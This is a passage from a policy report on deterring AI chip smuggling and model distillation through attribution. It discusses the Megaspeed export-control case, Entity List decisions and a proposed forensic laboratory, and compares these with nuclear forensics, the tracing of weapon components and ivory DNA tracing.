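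On June 24, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore. Local police questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang, and took her passport. They suspected that some servers sent on to Malaysia had ended up in China, and wanted Super Micro's shipping records to check. Singapore asked American officials for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September. It says it received little, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026), which quotes the Home Affairs Ministry. Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

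Singapore returned the passport in February 2026 because it didn't have enough evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. It gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from coming back.

The American investigation had changed hands by then. RedState's articles give two different causes for the pause in Commerce's work: a senior Commerce official who stepped in after Nvidia complained, and a request from the Justice Department. The request could have been part of an ordinary handover, since prosecutors often don't want a regulator questioning their witnesses. But in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren refers to reports that Commerce "muzzled" its investigators, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

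Megaspeed reportedly kept buying chips. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American press reports of more than $800 million in purchases for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. The figure suggests that Nvidia's refusal had limited effect, though purchases for Malaysia don't prove diversion. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who worked on export controls, has asked whether the refusal covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, which the joint statement doesn't address.

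On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. This came 17 months after the inspection in Singapore, but only about two weeks after the case made headlines following news reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing calls groundless. The attorney general has said that investigators haven't reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Officials may have had good reasons to wait, but smugglers could easily conclude that an investigation leads to a penalty only if it becomes a scandal.

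Business Standard reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and that it was still investigating. The lack of proof is weak evidence of innocence, since Nvidia says it couldn't look in all the boxes. As of the joint statement of November 17, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

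### How much the listing restricts

The notice cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or could become involved in diversion. It doesn't specify which products or recipients worried officials, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Shipments already on the way had 30 days to arrive.

McGuire argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's supply of AI chips. American export rules cover some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology. For some companies on the Entity List, a note called Footnote 4 extends this coverage, but Commerce left it off these entries. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so McGuire thinks the listing doesn't cover them.

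Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. A BIS spokesperson also says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This reading is more convincing, and BIS, which would enforce the rule, has publicly committed itself to it. The remaining gap probably covers less powerful foreign-made chips and some networking equipment.

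McGuire is right that the listing adds less than it would have a year earlier. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent. The listing mainly makes a licence less likely to be granted. It doesn't take away chips Megaspeed already has, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the next day that it would advise data centres not to give the seven companies space or services. That could hurt Megaspeed more than the listing.

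One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. It lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in 2024 and took a claim on the whole business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, calls the listing "erroneous" and plans to take legal action. Its denial could be true, since a loan doesn't show that the lender moved any servers, but the listing could still be lawful because the test covers future risk as well as past conduct.

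### The companies Washington held back from listing

In 2025 the same committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce didn't publish the decisions. Reuters revealed this in June 2026 in a report that The Straits Times published as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but didn't list them either.

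Commerce added nobody to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. By June 2026, the gap was the longest in more than a decade. Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China.

An unpublished decision has almost no deterrent effect. The companies kept access to whatever American goods they could already buy. Neither they nor their imitators knew that the committee had acted until the story broke, and they then also learned that a ruling against a company could have no consequences.

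### Penalties for distillation

American officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, but as of October 2026 they had not put any of those companies on the Entity List for it, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). The Apex listing in November concerned chips. In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue of distillation abroad and sent Beijing a formal protest. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Uren compares these measures to America's ineffective responses to two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft.

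The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would go further. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies have carried out "model extraction attacks" and which ones supply the fraudulent accounts. The committee that maintains the Entity List would then vote on whether to add these companies. The president could also freeze their American assets, and the government would publish a list of attackers.

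As introduced, the bill defines an attack broadly enough to include breaking terms of service that forbid using a model's answers to train another, even without false accounts. Officials may infer a user's purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, or from how well they match another model's development schedule. Many honest customers also send more queries when they are building a product, so timing should count for little unless other evidence supports it. The definition depends on querying the model, so despite the bill's title it doesn't clearly cover a hacker who copies the weights.

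In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. The bill passed a House committee in April, but it is not one of the three measures that, according to Eastland, congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence bill.

Other proposals would treat distillation as a crime or a security problem. A House committee report recommends referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Existing law may not support such a case, partly because it is unsettled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. A bill described in Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, would have a federal standards agency advise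 companies on their defences. That would be deterrence by denial, which works even when nobody knows who the distiller is.

### Arguments for holding back

The most practical objection to penalties is that China can retaliate. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and Just Security cites research showing that the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List could therefore hurt American manufacturers far more than DeepSeek. China's foreign ministry says the United States abuses the list to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, welcomed the reported restraint as a way to stabilise relations in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

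Penalties would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and asset freezes would raise difficult questions for firms that have built products on Chinese models.

Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security replies that distillation is different because it relies on false accounts, and that copyright owners can sue in American courts. This answer is reasonable on the law but may not persuade other governments to join in sanctions.

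The case for listing companies is that restraint lets the losses continue. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, told Reuters that the lack of listings was probably allowing American technology to reach adversaries. Listings also warn suppliers. Most American exporters have heard of DeepSeek, but they may not know that an obscure distributor sells chips to Chinese military universities. Naming the distributor would help them even if it deterred nobody, and it would probably provoke Beijing less than listing DeepSeek would.

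Just Security tries to reconcile the two positions with gradual penalties. The US government would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. It would freeze the three developers' assets only if they continued. At each stage, the government would explain what they had to do to get the penalties lifted. Just Security argues that the president should be free to withhold sanctions because this gives the government leverage.

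Baliga and colleagues, however, found that a defender deters more by committing itself in advance. Discretion may help officials change the behaviour of a company they have already caught, but the next company will look at how often they used that discretion to impose a penalty. After a year in which officials listed nobody, a promise to act within a fixed period would be more credible than another warning. Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed giving Commerce 30 days to decide on cases like Megaspeed's, which would at least prevent indefinite delay. A deadline for a decision is also safer than an automatic penalty, because officials could still reject weak evidence.

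The effect of a listing also depends on what it can take away. Chinese laboratories that could buy H200s under licence had a legal supply to lose, but Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped those sales. A laboratory that relies on smuggled chips or rents computing power abroad has less to lose. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions. Asset freezes are harder to escape this way because they automatically cover any company that the target owns at least half of.

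### What a working system would need

Parts of a forensic system already exist, but different companies and agencies run them for their own purposes.

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sales registry | Nvidia's and server makers' records of their own sales | Reliable records of resales, which the Chip Security Act could require |
| Reference library | Nvidia's chip certificates, teardown firms' samples and the weights of open models | A secure collection of fingerprints from closed models |
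| Evidence handling | Police procedures for seized goods | Common rules for preserving developers' logs and account records |
| Independent laboratory | Commercial chip teardowns and academic provenance tests | An examiner that both sides of a dispute would accept |
| Error-rate testing | Researchers' tests of their own methods | Blind tests run by someone else |
| Informant rewards | A proposal to pay informants a share of penalties | Legal authority and money to pay them |
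| Transit-country cooperation | Inspections and case-by-case requests | A dependable way to exchange records |

The independent laboratory is probably the hardest of these to create. The Commerce Department has the legal powers, but it also handles trade relations with China and has left findings unpublished for diplomatic reasons. Developers have the best records of distillation, but they compete with the companies they accuse. A university or private laboratory could do the technical work under contract, as long as its funding didn't depend on finding a match.

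A good procedure would also limit how much the parties have to trust the laboratory. Suppose a developer accuses a company of using its weights. The laboratory could give its examiners the suspect model mixed with 19 unrelated ones, without telling them which is which. Examiners who named exactly one model as a copy by guessing would pick the suspect only 1 time in 20. The laboratory could publish its method and its record on such tests while keeping the developer's prompts secret. It should also publish the results that clear the accused.

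Developers would need to share more evidence with each other, since a distiller can divide its queries among several models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do this, but Just Security reports that they hold back because they aren't sure what competition law allows. The government could address that with little effort by issuing guidance, as it did for sharing cybersecurity information in 2014.

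The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the distillation bill's programme would cost $35 million between 2026 and 2031, or about $7 million a year, including the equivalent of five full-time staff. That would pay for online platforms for sharing information and for reports to Congress, but not for a laboratory. Still, Megaspeed reportedly spent $7 million on chips in about two days, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

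Investigators also need time and expertise. Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes one bill that would extend the deadline for export-control cases from five years to ten, and another that would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time. More time would help prosecutors follow long supply chains, but it would also make it easier for the government to delay a decision.

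Paying informants could cost the government little, because the money would come out of penalties it might not otherwise collect. But a reward gives people a reason to exaggerate, and defence lawyers will point this out to a jury. BIS should therefore pay only for tips that lead to evidence it can confirm independently, such as a serial number or a bank transfer.

### Help from transit countries

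Singapore shows why an American registry wouldn't be enough. It accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but only 1 percent of the chips in use, according to 2025 statistics in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore's authorities know how local data centres use their chips, but they know much less about servers that a Singapore company buys and sends directly to Malaysia.

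Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to its own authorities. In February 2025 it charged three people who allegedly gave a false destination for servers, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). Such charges are useful when investigators can prove that a document was false but not where the chips went. American agents who want Singapore to prosecute must supply evidence of a crime under its law, not just a breach of American law.

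In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore and the United States were working out a mechanism for the United States to do its own enforcement. Asked whether Washington had helped with the Megaspeed investigation, he replied, "We did ask for some information – not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. American officials may have been protecting a criminal case or a secret source. But Singapore's prosecutors can't use evidence they never receive, and Alice Huang left the country while they were still asking for it.

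### Who would accept the finding

How much independent proof a finding needs depends on who has to act on it. An American exporter must obey an Entity List notice even if it doubts the evidence. The notice listing Megaspeed contained little evidence, but Malaysia responded within a day, perhaps because its data centres depend on American chips. Singapore's courts would want documents and witnesses. Beijing has rejected accusations from the White House and American intelligence agencies, and would probably reject one from an American laboratory too.

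An independent laboratory would therefore make the most difference to governments and companies that could impose a penalty but have no strong reason to take Washington's word. A bank in Singapore might close a distributor's account based on a report from examiners it trusted, but hesitate if the only evidence came from a developer that competed with the accused company or from a government negotiating a trade deal with China.

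## What nuclear forensics and other tracing systems show

The 2022 proposal for AI forensics laboratories was modelled on nuclear forensics, in which scientists examine uranium, plutonium and other radioactive material found outside legal control to determine what it is and where it came from. They have done this since the early 1990s, long enough to compare the results with what supporters hoped for.

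### How scientists trace uranium

Uranium atoms come in several versions, called isotopes, that differ in weight. In natural uranium, 0.72 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, and uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 counts as highly enriched. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

The other isotopes reveal some of the material's history. Uranium-236, for example, forms inside reactors, so uranium that looks unused but contains it must include recycled reactor fuel. *Nuclear Forensics* (Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, 2015) describes two powders that police found in an illegal amphetamine laboratory in Australia. Both contained uranium-236 and less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Australia has no enrichment plants, so the powders must have come from abroad.

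Impurities are another kind of clue. Ore carries traces of other elements, and each stage of processing removes some and adds others. The rare earth elements are especially useful because they are chemically so alike that processing barely changes their proportions. In another Australian drug raid, police found uranium concentrate in an old Vegemite jar. Its rare earths, strontium and lead matched those of Mary Kathleen, a closed mine. But under a microscope the powder looked quite different from a known sample of the mine's product, and its apparent age didn't fit the production period that the impurities suggested.

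Scientists can estimate the age because uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. Purifying uranium removes the thorium and resets the clock. Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,500 years, so t years after purification the ratio of thorium-230 atoms to uranium-234 atoms is roughly

Th/U = 0.0000028 × t

A sample with 17 thorium atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms is therefore about six years old. If the purification left some thorium behind, the sample will look older than it is. In one international exercise, this clock correctly dated a piece of uranium metal to 2003, but a second clock based on a different element gave 1976.

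Scientists can measure the age and enrichment of nuclear material without comparing it with other samples. Matching its pattern of impurities to a mine or factory requires a reference library, and Keegan and colleagues say that gaps in these libraries can limit an investigation. Governments are reluctant to fill the gaps because the data could reveal military and commercial secrets.

Investigators with a poor reference library can still trace material if it has few possible sources. In 2003, a European laboratory examined four fuel pellets from Lithuania. It identified the type of reactor they were made for from their size, shape and enrichment. Only one reactor of that type was operating in the world, at the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania. The pellets dated from the end of 1990, which was consistent with intelligence that they came from a fuel assembly stolen from Ignalina in 1992.

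### The uranium in the blue bag

On June 27, 2011, police in Moldova arrested six people for trying to sell highly enriched uranium. The police had seized 4.4 grams. According to *Enhancing Non-Proliferation Partnerships in the Black Sea Region* (2011), a report by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the sellers claimed to have 9 kilograms and wanted about $30 million for it. The report puts the amount needed for a bomb at 25 kilograms.

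The fullest public account comes from the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom. The uranium sample changed hands several times before it reached a buyer who was working with the police. FBI agents flew it to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has a classified library of nuclear material from around the world. Moldovan officials say the laboratory's preliminary report concluded that Russia had produced the uranium, and that it closely resembled samples seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001.

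Livermore's analysis of the Moldovan sample is not public, but Keegan and colleagues compare the other two:

| | Bulgaria, 1999 | Paris, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 72.69% | 72.57% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.13% | 12.15% |
| Plutonium, relative to uranium | 2.8 parts per billion | 2.2 parts per billion |
| Last purified | November 1993, give or take 50 days | November 1994, give or take 100 days |

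Uranium-236 levels this high are unusual, and the near-identical figures suggest that both samples came from the same factory and process, though the dates are too far apart for a single batch. Both samples were black powders in glass ampoules, packed in similar lead cylinders with yellow wax. American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the isotopes and other evidence pointed to Mayak, a closed nuclear complex in the Ural mountains.

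The laboratory work was impressive, but it left most of the criminal case unresolved. The dates show when a factory purified the uranium but don't establish when somebody stole it. They fall in a period when some Russian nuclear sites had no computerised inventory and weren't paying their guards, so the missing records may never have existed.

The analysis also couldn't show how much more uranium the sellers had. Livermore scientists wrote that the Bulgarian ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples of each production run. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, said a thief could easily have swept a roomful of such samples into a suitcase. If that is what happened, three matching ampoules don't prove there was a larger stock. A Moldovan investigator spoke of a 10-kilogram stock, while *Investigators Suspect Crime Ring Was Trying to Sell Weapons-Grade Uranium*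 (Butler, 2011) cites officials who said 1 kilogram was still in criminal hands.

The police identified the sellers by monitoring their calls, emails and Skype conversations, much as American agents did in the chip cases. A court sentenced one of the middlemen, a provincial lawyer, to five years in prison. The alleged leader, a former Russian colonel, is thought to have fled to Russia, which didn't answer Moldova's requests for information about him. Across the three cases, prosecutors in Bulgaria, France and Moldova charged seven people, and officials regard all seven as low-level members of a ring.

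Russia also did not accept where the uranium came from. Livermore had earlier sent half a gram of the Bulgarian sample to a Moscow institute and paid it $50,000 for an independent analysis. The institute confirmed Livermore's measurements but said that any nuclear state with the right facilities could have made the material. Similarly, a neutral laboratory might get two AI companies to agree on how alike their models are, but the companies could still disagree about the reason for the likeness.

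Moldovan police believe a single group was behind all three samples. If they are right, losing two samples and several couriers over 12 years did not stop the group from trying again. It may have had little to fear from the laboratory, which could identify the factory but not the group.

### Levi's case for deterring the supplier

Most supporters of nuclear forensics hope to deter governments more than smugglers. Terrorists can't make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so they would have to steal it from a state, buy it or be given it. A government that would not dare attack the United States openly might be tempted to supply a bomb if it could stay anonymous.

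The physicist Michael Levi argued in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2004) that if investigators could trace a bomb to its supplier, the supplier would face the same threat of massive retaliation as a country that launched a missile. Investigators would have to work from the debris, since the explosion would vaporise the bomb. American scientists had practice at this, having inferred details of Soviet bombs from fallout until atmospheric testing stopped in 1963.

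Levi wanted the United States to focus its threat of retaliation on nuclear attacks rather than transfers of nuclear material. A grapefruit-sized ball of plutonium is easy to miss at a border. Even if American agents caught a North Korean shipment, North Korea might doubt that Washington would retaliate while thousands of artillery pieces were aimed at Seoul. Few people would doubt that it would respond if an American city were destroyed.

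In the expected-penalty formula, this means that F, the supplier's loss from punishment, is already enormous, and q, the chance that punishment follows identification, is close to 1. Only p, the chance of being identified, is in doubt, and forensics can raise it. These are close to the best possible conditions for deterrence by attribution.

Levi later became more cautious about whom to threaten. In 2004 he thought the United States would have little to lose by retaliating against North Korea or Iran even if terrorists had stolen the material, though he considered military retaliation against Russia unwise. By 2008, some strategists wanted to hold every nuclear state accountable for a theft. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, replied that threatening Russia or Pakistan over poor security would probably increase the danger. A government that expected punishment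 for losing a bomb would be less likely to report the loss, which would give other countries less chance of recovering it. He made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might sell nuclear material deliberately, but now recommended against overthrowing them, so that they would still have a reason to help find any other bombs.

The same objection applies to stolen model weights. Heavy fines for developers that lose their weights would encourage better security, but they would also give a developer that discovered a theft a reason not to report it. A law could weaken that incentive by reducing the fine for developers that report quickly.

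### Doubts about the evidence, the timing and the audience

In *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, Phillips (2007) warned against relying heavily on forensics to justify retaliation. He supported developing the best possible forensics, at least to guide the response to an attack, but called the prospects for deterrence uncertain. The Moldovan case shows one reason for doubt. If terrorists had exploded that uranium, the best evidence would have pointed to a Russian factory without showing whether an official had sold the uranium or a thief had stolen it.

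Phillips proposed that the United States keep its declared policy ambiguous. This seems to conflict with Baliga and colleagues' finding that a defender deters more by committing in advance. But in their model, the defender should also show restraint when the evidence is ambiguous, and a government can't easily promise restraint after a nuclear attack. Levi proposed a middle course in 2008, in which the president would announce that retaliation might follow "compelling but imperfect evidence".

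Baxter (2015), in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics*, argues that the evidence would arrive too late. He estimates that a laboratory would need 21 to 90 days to identify the source of a bomb, which he calls optimistic. He found that governments took a median of 12 days to respond with arrests or force to 263 major terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004. The median was 10 days for the 54 attacks he classed as chemical, biological or radiological, and in 34 of those the government acted without having established who the attackers were.

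Those figures are a poor guide to how a government would respond to a nuclear attack. The responses Baxter studied include arrests and small-arms fire, mostly against groups that the government could reach easily. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would be far graver, and leaders would have good reason to wait for laboratory results. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, Britain and the United States took almost three years to charge two Libyan agents. Baxter is more persuasive when he argues that public pressure could push a government to act on the first plausible intelligence. He also accepts that forensics could still rule out innocent countries, an important benefit when a government might otherwise go to war against the wrong one.

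A different objection concerns what potential suppliers know. In *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence*, Michael Miller (2007) reviewed the unclassified literature and found the technology well developed but not foolproof, "such that nuclear attribution currently provides little deterrent value". He thought it would help to publicise what laboratories can do and to let an international group assess the evidence after an attack. He expected a library of nuclear fingerprints to be useful but to add very little deterrence. A reference library for AI might have the same limitation, though it would be one of the easier things to build.

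Two other political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, think all of this understates how easily the United States could find the culprit. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they report that investigators identified the group responsible for 73 percent of high-casualty terrorist attacks. For moderate- and high-casualty attacks on the territory of the United States or its major allies, the figure was 97 percent. They credit informants, intercepted calls and tips from allies rather than laboratory work. They also expect very few suspects, since few countries sponsor terrorism and, by their count, Pakistan was the only one of those that had a bomb or enough material to make one.

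Lieber and Press measured how often the terrorist group was identified, and they have to assume that finding its sponsor would then be simple. Still, an investigator with five suspects needs much less from a laboratory than one with 500. Governments also search hardest when the harm is greatest. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the identification rate in Lieber and Press's data was only 40 percent for attacks that killed fewer than five people. A diverted shipment of servers won't set off the kind of search that would follow a nuclear explosion.

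### What thirty years without an attack can prove

The fact that no terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear bomb is very weak evidence that forensics works as a deterrent. None did so before the 1990s either, when a bomb would have been harder to trace. There are also several other explanations. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) recounts how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian technology. Governments may also have refused to give terrorists a bomb because they didn't trust them with it.

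The lack of an attack in the past 30 years is only weak evidence that forensics deters suppliers, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of no attack over that period was 99 percent if forensics deters suppliers, and 95 percent if it doesn't, because such attacks are so difficult anyway. Someone who started out 50 percent sure that forensics deters suppliers should now be 51 percent sure (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95)).

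Smuggling is more common than nuclear terrorism, but seizure records are still a weak test of deterrence. A list published by the Center for Public Integrity has 12 seizures from 1992 to 1995 and seven from 1996 to 2011. Over the same period, the United States paid for fences, sensors and training at Russian nuclear sites, part of about $4 billion in aid, which could also explain the fall. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look and how skilled the smugglers are, so a fall could mean that there was less smuggling or that smugglers got better at avoiding detection.

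*VEO perception of targets' ability to attribute the attack* (2012), a literature review by START, an American terrorism research centre, found no systematic studies of whether attribution deters terrorism or crime, and gave the idea an empirical support score of zero. The Danish study of DNA databases has since provided good evidence that attribution deters ordinary crime, but it is little help in judging whether attribution would deter a government from supplying a bomb.

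The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) acknowledges that the deterrent effect is hard to quantify because nobody can know exactly what was deterred. Its expert committee nevertheless agrees with policymakers that a capable programme deters "by its visible existence". That judgement is reasonable, but it is not a finding from data, and several committee members had spent their careers in nuclear weapons and security programmes.

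The committee also found that the programme had become less capable. American nuclear forensics improved until the end of 2016, but the Department of Homeland Security and a Pentagon agency cut its funding in 2017 and 2018. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* points out that the government's 2018 strategy promised better forensics specifically to deter states from helping terrorists. An adversary who knew about the cuts would have had reason to doubt that promise. In January 2021, a new White House policy gave the lead to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons.

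Part of the difficulty is paying for a laboratory that everyone hopes will never have a real case. An official told an earlier committee that agencies were like customers who want a single glass of wine when somebody first has to pay for a winery. The 2021 report therefore recommends giving laboratories routine work to maintain their skills. A forensic laboratory for AI would find practice more easily because there are many diverted servers and disputed models to examine.

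Governments are still investing in the idea. American and British nuclear forensics experts met in late 2025 as part of a group meant to prevent or deter proliferation, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap up* (2026). Grey Dynamics' *Nuclear Forensics* reports that an official at a 2025 American debris-collection exercise said it helps deny attackers anonymity. Such exercises can show that the teams are ready, and publicity about them may impress potential suppliers, but they can't show whether any supplier has changed its plans.

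### Nuclear material, chips and weights compared

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural signature | Isotopes, impurities and age | Design and manufacturing process, the same for every copy | Patterns left by training, which descendants tend to keep |
| Assigned identity | Usually none on loose powder; fuel may carry markings | Serial number and secret key | A watermark, if the owner added one |
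| Ease of copying | Impossible; making more takes a large industrial plant | Very difficult | Takes hours and leaves the original in place |
| Number of items | A limited number of stockpiles, measured by weight | Millions | Few leading models, but any number of copies |
| Possible suppliers | A few dozen countries at most | One main designer, but very many resellers | Few developers, but many insiders and intruders |
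| Does use reveal the theft? | An explosion does | No | Only if outsiders can see the model or its answers |
| Does recovery undo the harm? | Yes, if it comes before use | Mostly, but not the computing already done | No |
| Credible penalty | Military force against a state; prison for smugglers | Prison, trade restrictions and loss of supply | Prison or sanctions, if the thief is within reach |

The most important difference is that scientists who trace a bomb to a country's reactor have found the party that Levi wants to threaten, while investigators who trace a smuggled chip to Nvidia, or stolen weights to the laboratory that trained them, have found the legitimate seller or the victim. A chip's serial number can at least lead them to its first buyer. Nuclear forensics is strongest at finding the origin, which is the part of an AI case that investigators are most likely to know already.

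Investigators can identify chips more precisely than nuclear material. Livermore could determine that two powders probably came from the same factory but different batches, while Nvidia can determine when it shipped a particular board. But tracing a chip by its serial number requires a sales registry, whereas uranium carries its signature even if nobody kept records.

A careful inventory should eventually reveal the theft of a kilogram of uranium, and once the police recover the uranium, nobody else can use it. Neither is true of model weights, because the thief takes only a copy.

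The penalties differ even more. Levi could assume retaliation because a nuclear attack would be so terrible. Nobody expects the United States to bomb a country over servers, and officials were slow even to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The weak term in the formula is p for nuclear attacks, but often q for chips and weights. Better laboratories can raise q only if officials are holding back for lack of proof.

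AI investigators have more chances to learn than nuclear investigators do. Chip diversion is common enough for researchers to compare its frequency before and after a new tracing rule, and they can try provenance tests on thousands of public models, whereas nobody can run such experiments on nuclear terrorism.

### Electronic components from missiles and drones

The closest parallel to tracing AI chips is tracing the ordinary electronics inside weapons. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends investigators to war zones to take apart captured or crashed weapons. They photograph the markings on each component and ask its manufacturer who bought it. Factories commonly stamp date codes on components, so the newest code gives the earliest date the weapon could have been built.

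In January 2024 the group examined a North Korean missile that had struck Kharkiv, Ukraine. It recorded more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three quarters of them from US-based companies. Their date codes showed that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. So despite heavy sanctions, North Korea had obtained the parts and built them into a missile within a few years of their manufacture.

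*Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by the Royal United Services Institute in London, identified at least 450 types of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Most were everyday parts that distributors sell in huge numbers, so the evidence can often establish only the type of part. In one Brooklyn smuggling case, prosecutors said that parts with the same make, model and part number as the defendants' shipments had turned up in captured Russian equipment. This shows that parts of the kind shipped were used in Russian equipment, but not that those particular parts reached the battlefield. A server with a unique serial number would be better evidence.

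The tracing changed what governments and companies do. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan used the finds to draw up a common list of high-priority goods, and they asked exporters to check orders for them especially carefully. Its effect on smugglers is less clear. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions, found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Even that drop could be due to the sanctions themselves rather than to fear of being traced.

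### DNA from seized ivory

Samuel Wasser, a biologist at the University of Washington, traces ivory by comparing its DNA with a reference library of samples, taken largely from elephant dung. Elephants in different parts of Africa differ slightly in their DNA. Wasser's team collected samples across the continent, mapped how common each genetic variant was, and worked out where a seized tusk's combination of variants was most likely to occur. The method can typically place a tusk within about 300 kilometres of where the elephant lived.

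In 2015 Wasser and colleagues published results for 28 large ivory seizures in the journal *Science*. Most of the recent ivory came from two areas, one covering parts of Tanzania and Mozambique and the other where Gabon, Cameroon and the Republic of the Congo meet. Customs officers usually know only the port a container left from, which may be a long way from where poachers killed the elephants. From the results, governments learned where extra rangers would be most useful.

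The team then found a way to link shipments. An elephant has two tusks, and traffickers often send them in different containers. If DNA shows that tusks in two seizures came from the same animal, the same traffickers probably handled both shipments. In 2018 the team used such pairs, along with shipping details, to link seizures to three large networks operating from Kenya, Uganda and Togo. It later also matched tusks from parents, offspring and siblings, which produced many more links. Chip investigators could do something similar without a laboratory. If servers from one order turn up in two seizures, the same broker may have handled both.

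Linking shipments doesn't guarantee that a conviction will stand. A Kenyan court sentenced Feisal Mohamed Ali, an alleged ringleader whom the DNA work connected to several seizures, to 20 years in prison in 2016. An appeal judge freed him two years later because of flaws in the case.

Poaching has fallen, but there is no good evidence that DNA tracing caused it. In *Nature Communications* in 2019, Hauenstein and colleagues estimated that poachers killed more than 10 percent of Africa's elephants in 2011 and less than 4 percent in 2017. Poaching rates rose and fell with the price of ivory in China, while differences between places were related to poverty and corruption. They didn't test the effect of tracing. Wasser's work has clearly helped investigators, but some poachers may never have heard of it.

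### The makers of engineered organisms

Genetic engineers also leave traces, since they choose among many ways to write a piece of DNA and tend to reuse favourite parts. Researchers have used plasmids to train computer models to guess which laboratory designed a given sequence. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that laboratories build and share through a public repository with the designer's name attached.

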